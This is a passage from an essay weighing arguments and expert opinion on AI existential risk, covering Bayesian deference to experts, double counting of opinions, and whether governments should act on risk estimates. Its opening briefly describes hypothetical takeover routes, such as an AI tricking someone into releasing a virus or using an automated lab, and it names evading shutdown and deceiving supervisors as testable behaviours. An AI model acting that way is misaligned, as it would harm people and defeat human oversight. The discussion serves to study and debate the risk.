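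Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that AI could produce a lethal virus. He compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes everything collapse. He said that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Instructions for chemical weapons have been on the internet for years, but such weapons are rare because governments control the materials and the police enforce the law.

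Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that a machine might use an automated laboratory instead. He also said the details hardly matter, because a system that improved itself without human help would find methods nobody has imagined. It would not need to seize existing nuclear weapons if it could build its own or invent something more advanced. Xing called this kind of argument "handwaving" and wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone based laws on it.

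Larsen explains how software could act in the physical world but doesn't answer Xing's point that the virus would probably fail. Soares's reply is harder to assess. A forecast can be reasonable without details, as when we predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. But we trust that forecast because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. And if the details matter so little that ruling out a route to catastrophe would not lower Soares's estimate, then by the conservation of expected evidence, finding that route open should not raise it.

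Khlaaf's demand is fair for parts of the risk claim but too strict for the whole, because nobody can test human extinction. Researchers can test whether AI systems evade shutdown, deceive their supervisors or help people make dangerous viruses. People who put the risk at 10% would be more convincing if they said in advance which results would lower their estimate to 1%.

Xing and Khlaaf know the technology well, had heard the same warnings as everyone else, and were not persuaded. Xing is one of the few people in the dispute with training in both AI and biology. Their objections are strongest against the claim that AI will kill everyone within ten years, because physical obstacles take time to overcome. They are weaker against the risk claim, which has no deadline and includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control.

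## Combining researchers' attitudes with the arguments themselves

A reader who has followed the exchange between Xing and Soares has started to judge the arguments herself, so she no longer depends entirely on what AI researchers think. But she still has to decide how much weight to give their attitudes. Some writers think she should almost ignore those attitudes once she understands the arguments, and others think she should almost ignore her own opinion.

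### When arguments replace authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Most people would believe the geologist. But if both write out full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, Yudkowsky argues that the geologist's fame gives him a small advantage at best, provided that the reader can follow the arguments.

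Yudkowsky explains why with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is running, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once she knows that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90% and the time of day stops mattering, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. In the same way, the truth of a claim influences experts through the evidence and arguments for it. Someone who knows those arguments fully learns nothing more from the experts' opinions:

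P(claim | arguments, experts' opinions) = P(claim | arguments)

Some invented numbers show how this works for AI risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a strong argument for the risk claim exists if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. Researchers are concerned 90% of the time if the argument is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak. A reader initially thinks the risk claim has a 20% chance of being true.

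| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher is concerned | 1.85 | 31.7% |
| The argument is strong | 2.67 | 40.0% |
| The argument is strong and a researcher is concerned | 2.67 | 40.0% |
| The argument is weak and a researcher is concerned | 0.29 | 6.7% |

If she multiplied the ratios of 1.85 and 2.67, she would reach 55.3% instead of 40%, because she would be counting the argument twice, once directly and once through the researcher who had read it.

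But hardly anyone knows the arguments fully. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another wrote, 17 years later, that audiences tend to overestimate their ability to follow technical arguments, and that popular cranks often debate better than experts.

Suppose the reader in the example recognises a strong argument only 70% of the time and mistakes a weak one for strong 30% of the time. If she judges the argument strong, her estimate rises from 20% to 27.0%, and learning that a researcher is also concerned raises it to 35.8%. The researcher's opinion is useful to her again because it helps her check her own judgement of the argument.

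Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He writes that good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may require intuitions from thirty years of experience. In a comment, he made an exception for global warming, where so many observations matter that a layperson does better to choose an authority than to check the evidence.

Laypeople can check some parts of the arguments about AI risk for themselves. Once a layperson has checked the arithmetic of the off-switch game, a professor's opinion of it should hardly matter to her. But she can't easily judge whether training will make real systems uncertain about their goals, as the game assumes, so researchers' opinions on that remain valuable.

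### Counting yourself as one opinion among many

Gregory Lewis takes nearly the opposite position in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other "epistemic peer", meaning someone equally likely to judge the question correctly. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge, is 40% sure, after they have told each other everything they know. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too. If Adam moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves still convinces him, he counts the leaves twice, because he already used them to reach 80%.

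Lewis compares our judgement to a sundial and the judgement of experts who know far more than we do to an atomic clock. Anyone who dismisses the experts as biased has to show that her own judgement is better, which is harder than showing that theirs is poor. Many people who argue about AI risk would fail this test. For example, a blogger may prove that AI researchers have forecast badly without showing that bloggers forecast well.

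However, a novice who wants to defer to the experts on AI risk first has to decide who they are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, but physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A novice today could defer to published AI researchers, safety researchers or superforecasters, and get very different answers. Lewis admits that choosing and weighting such groups begins to look like judging the question itself. If the groups remain hopelessly divided, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

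Giving experts equal weight can also produce very different estimates, depending on how their views are combined. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The plain average is about 50%, which neither man believes. Another common method is to multiply their odds and take the square root. If "effectively zero" means one in 10,000, the combined odds are √(99 × 0.0001) = 0.0995, or a probability of 9%. If it means one in a million, the result is 1%. A novice who gives both men equal weight could therefore end up anywhere from 1% to 50%.

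Lewis concedes that plain averaging is not quite right, and gives a case where it fails completely. Two people each see a different one of two coins, and both coins show heads. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads, so the average is 50%. But once they hear each other's estimates, both should be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Likewise, if two AI researchers have different reasons for concern, those reasons together may justify more concern than either researcher feels alone.

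### Disagreement between equals

Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) begins with advisers whose judgement we trust completely. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds, you should believe what she would believe if she knew. A reader in late 2026 who defers to ESPAI's respondents is in a similar position, because they answered in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face. She has to use some judgement of her own to guess what they would say if they knew about it.

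Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He defends the equal weight view for disagreements between peers, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Otherwise, he argues, you could come to think you are the better judge just by noticing that the two of you often disagree and assuming that your peer made most of the mistakes. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, also defends a conciliatory position, on which disagreement should move you towards the other person's view.

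If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and an equally reliable one reads 72, you have no reason to trust yours just because it is yours. But if people treated disagreements on every controversial question this way, they might have to suspend judgement on nearly everything interesting, though Elga denies that his view leads to this. On AI risk, the harder problem is identifying peers, since the people who disagree often differ in how they think about the future in general, as the two sides did in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate.

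Conciliatory views also seem to undermine themselves. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so its supporters should apparently become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice in such a case. He recommends moving toward other people's views on many subjects but not on disagreement itself, and Lewis makes a similar exception for modesty. Someone who only wants to estimate AI risk can accept this exception with little difficulty, even if it looks convenient.

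Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects equal weight because he thinks it neglects the evidence people were judging. Suppose the evidence about AI supports a 10% estimate. One researcher assesses it correctly and says 10%, while an equally qualified colleague misreads it and says 50%. If they average their estimates, both will say 30%, even though only one of them reasoned well. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what they should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on each other's opinions, so the researcher who said 10% may revise that estimate less than the colleague revises theirs.

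Kelly also describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident and the other slightly less. Each has always considered the other's figure reasonable, so it is hard to see why either should change their own. A defender of equal weight can reply that any body of evidence justifies exactly one degree of confidence. Kelly calls this an extremely strong claim, and it is especially hard to believe about AI risk, where nobody can show that the evidence supports 10% rather than 12%.

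The weakness of Kelly's position is that people who misread the evidence think they have read it correctly. Both researchers in the example would feel entitled to keep their views, and neither could tell by introspection which of them was right to do so.

| Position | What a novice should do | What a specialist should do |
|---|---|---|
| Argument screens off authority (Yudkowsky) | Rely on experts wherever she can't follow the technical steps | Judge the arguments, and give others' opinions a little weight in case they know something she doesn't |
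| Strong modesty (Lewis) | Adopt the consensus of the best-placed experts, or stay very unsure if there is none | Count her own opinion as one among many, even while she argues for it |
| Equal weight (Elga) | Move most of the way towards people who judge better than she does | Move halfway towards a single peer who disagrees |
| Total evidence (Kelly) | Rely mostly on opinions, because they are most of the evidence she has | Weigh the original evidence and her peers' opinions together |

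The four positions are similar for novices but differ widely for specialists. A reader who knows little about AI can therefore take researchers seriously without first settling the philosophical dispute. She most needs an honest view of how much she understands.

### How double counting happens

Suppose Beatrice follows Lewis's advice and announces 60% instead of her original 40%, while Adam keeps saying 80%. Charlie thinks 40% is right, averages their two figures with his own, and gets 60%. The average of the three original opinions is only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because Adam's opinion has influenced him both directly and through Beatrice.

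One reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* reported unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn:

guess = D × average of earlier guesses + (1 − D) × own observation

The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the truth. If D is one half, for example, the average of ten guesses is only as accurate as the average of 5.7 independent ones.

Lewis suggests that people keep two estimates, one based on their own judgment alone and one that also accounts for everyone else's views. The first is easier for others to use. Published estimates of AI risk often mix the two. For example, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%. He said he had tried to "hazily incorporate" considerations from an outside view, which can include other people's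 opinions. Anyone who averages his figure with a survey may count some of those opinions twice.

Once an analyst knows that survey respondents are concerned, employees' public concern has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if both groups are reacting to the same events.

### A combined estimate from 20%

In this example, again with invented inputs, an analyst starts with a 20% probability for the risk claim. She gives AI researchers' past indifference a ratio of 0.8. She would have used a lower ratio if she thought most of them had examined the claim and rejected it, but much of their indifference was inattention. She gives the rise in concern in surveys a ratio of 1.5 and the public concern of AI companies' employees, considered on its own, a ratio of 1.3.

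| How she treats the later concern | Its ratio | Odds afterwards | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and employees are independent | 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 1.95 = 0.39 | 28.1% |
| Both partly reflect the same events | 1.6 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 1.6 = 0.32 | 24.2% |
| She has already counted those events | 1.1 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.22 | 18.0% |

A joint ratio of 1.6 means that the employees' attitudes add a factor of only 1.07 once she knows the survey results. The factor is small because survey respondents and employees had both watched language models improve for years. It stays above 1 because the employees have also seen later models and may know things that their companies haven't published.

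In the last row, her starting 20% already includes what she concluded from the models' progress, so researchers' concern about that progress adds little evidence, and their earlier indifference lowers her estimate to slightly below 20%. But she should treat the indifference in the same way. If many researchers were calm because AI seemed far off, and she has already considered how far off it is, their calm adds little evidence either. Changing 0.8 to 0.95 to reflect this gives her 20.7%. This illustrates Yudkowsky's argument that researchers' attitudes should barely change the estimate of someone who has already weighed their reasons.

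The next table starts from the middle case, 24.2%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Estimate | Higher value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5% | 6.3% | 50% | 56.1% |
| Ratio for past indifference | 0.5 | 16.7% | 1 | 28.6% |
| Joint ratio for later concern | 1 | 16.7% | 3 | 37.5% |

The starting estimate matters most. Moving someone from 5% to 50% on the basis of researchers' attitudes would require a combined likelihood ratio of 19, far above anything in this example. Arguing about surveys will therefore do little to resolve strong disagreements about AI risk.

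A novice who has no starting estimate she trusts can borrow one from researchers, such as ESPAI's median of 10%. That estimate already reflects researchers' views, so if she then multiplies by 1.5 because researchers are concerned, she counts their views twice.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these results. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can extrapolate from similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. She can calculate from a reliable model, as scientists do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and governance. Otherwise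 she has to rely on her own judgement, which produces what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, also acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom).

They doubt that a good track record can make up for this. One forecaster might know the true probability of every event, while another also knows it but never says less than 1%. Showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. By the same formulas, if the second forecaster never went below 10%, it would take around ten thousand or a million. A person who greatly exaggerates the probability of unlikely disasters can therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions.

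Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict, such as companies that would lose from limits on openly released models, and that a guess nobody can explain does not provide one. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply aggregate researchers' answers. They also note that officials interpret the same numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

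Grace usually answers such criticism by saying that policymakers have to guess anyway. An official who leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the risk were small or regulation too costly, even if he never writes down a number. Writing one down would at least let others challenge it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus makes the related point that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to forecast progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but not to forecast extinction.

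Grace's reply applies to Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be so confident if nobody can estimate that risk. They would presumably answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Even if a government has to guess at the risk, though, Grace's reply doesn't show that it may impose costly rules because of that guess.

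Another reader raised a problem with the risk claim. Estimating how dangerous something is without countermeasures requires imagining the world without them. This is fairly easy for climate change, because companies have little reason to cut emissions unless somebody rewards or forces them. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable simply because customers want products that follow instructions. Two people who both give the risk claim 20% may therefore disagree about how much safety work would happen anyway and about what "much more" means.

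### Deciding whether to investigate

Governments and research funders can make some decisions without a precise estimate. Suppose restrictions cost 22 units and would avert a loss of 100 units if the risk claim is true. They are worthwhile if the claim's probability is above 22%. The analyst would impose them at 24.2% or 28.1% but not at 18.0%, so her decision depends on how she handled double counting.

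Now suppose she can first spend 1 unit on research that will settle whether the claim is true. At 18.0%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 18 units, while researching first and restricting AI only if the claim is true has an expected cost of 1 + 0.18 × 22, or about 5. At 28.1%, immediate restrictions cost 22 units, and researching first has an expected cost of about 7. Researching first is better at any probability between about 1.3% and 95%. Real research seldom settles such a question, and it would have to finish before the danger arrived. If it had a one in ten chance of settling the question, it would be worthwhile over the same range if it cost 0.1 units.

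The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. If the possible loss in the example were 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold at which research becomes worthwhile would be a probability of about 0.1%.

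Price criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to rule out a danger that some leading AI researchers take seriously. He thinks that people who want to dismiss the concern, even experts in AI, need to be much surer than people who want to investigate it.

He is right about what to do, but the size of the stakes is not evidence about what is true. An analyst whose estimate is 18% should not raise it just because extinction would be terrible. The same arithmetic can also justify too much, since with a loss of 1,000 units the restrictions become worthwhile at 2.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this and compare it to Pascal's wager. Price answers a similar objection by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those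 probabilities guesses.

Price's answer is more convincing for research than for restrictions, because the decision to do research can stay the same even if the numbers are badly wrong. If ESPAI's median of 10% is five times too high, 2% still justifies the research in the example. This supports Grace's view that the survey is a better reason to study the danger than to act on the exact figures.

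People who doubt the risk can also accept investigation more easily than restrictions. A government that funds tests of whether AI systems evade shutdown spends some public money but does not stop anyone from building or releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and producing that evidence takes research. Xing, who wanted physical evidence before anyone based laws on the danger, could support paying researchers to look for it.
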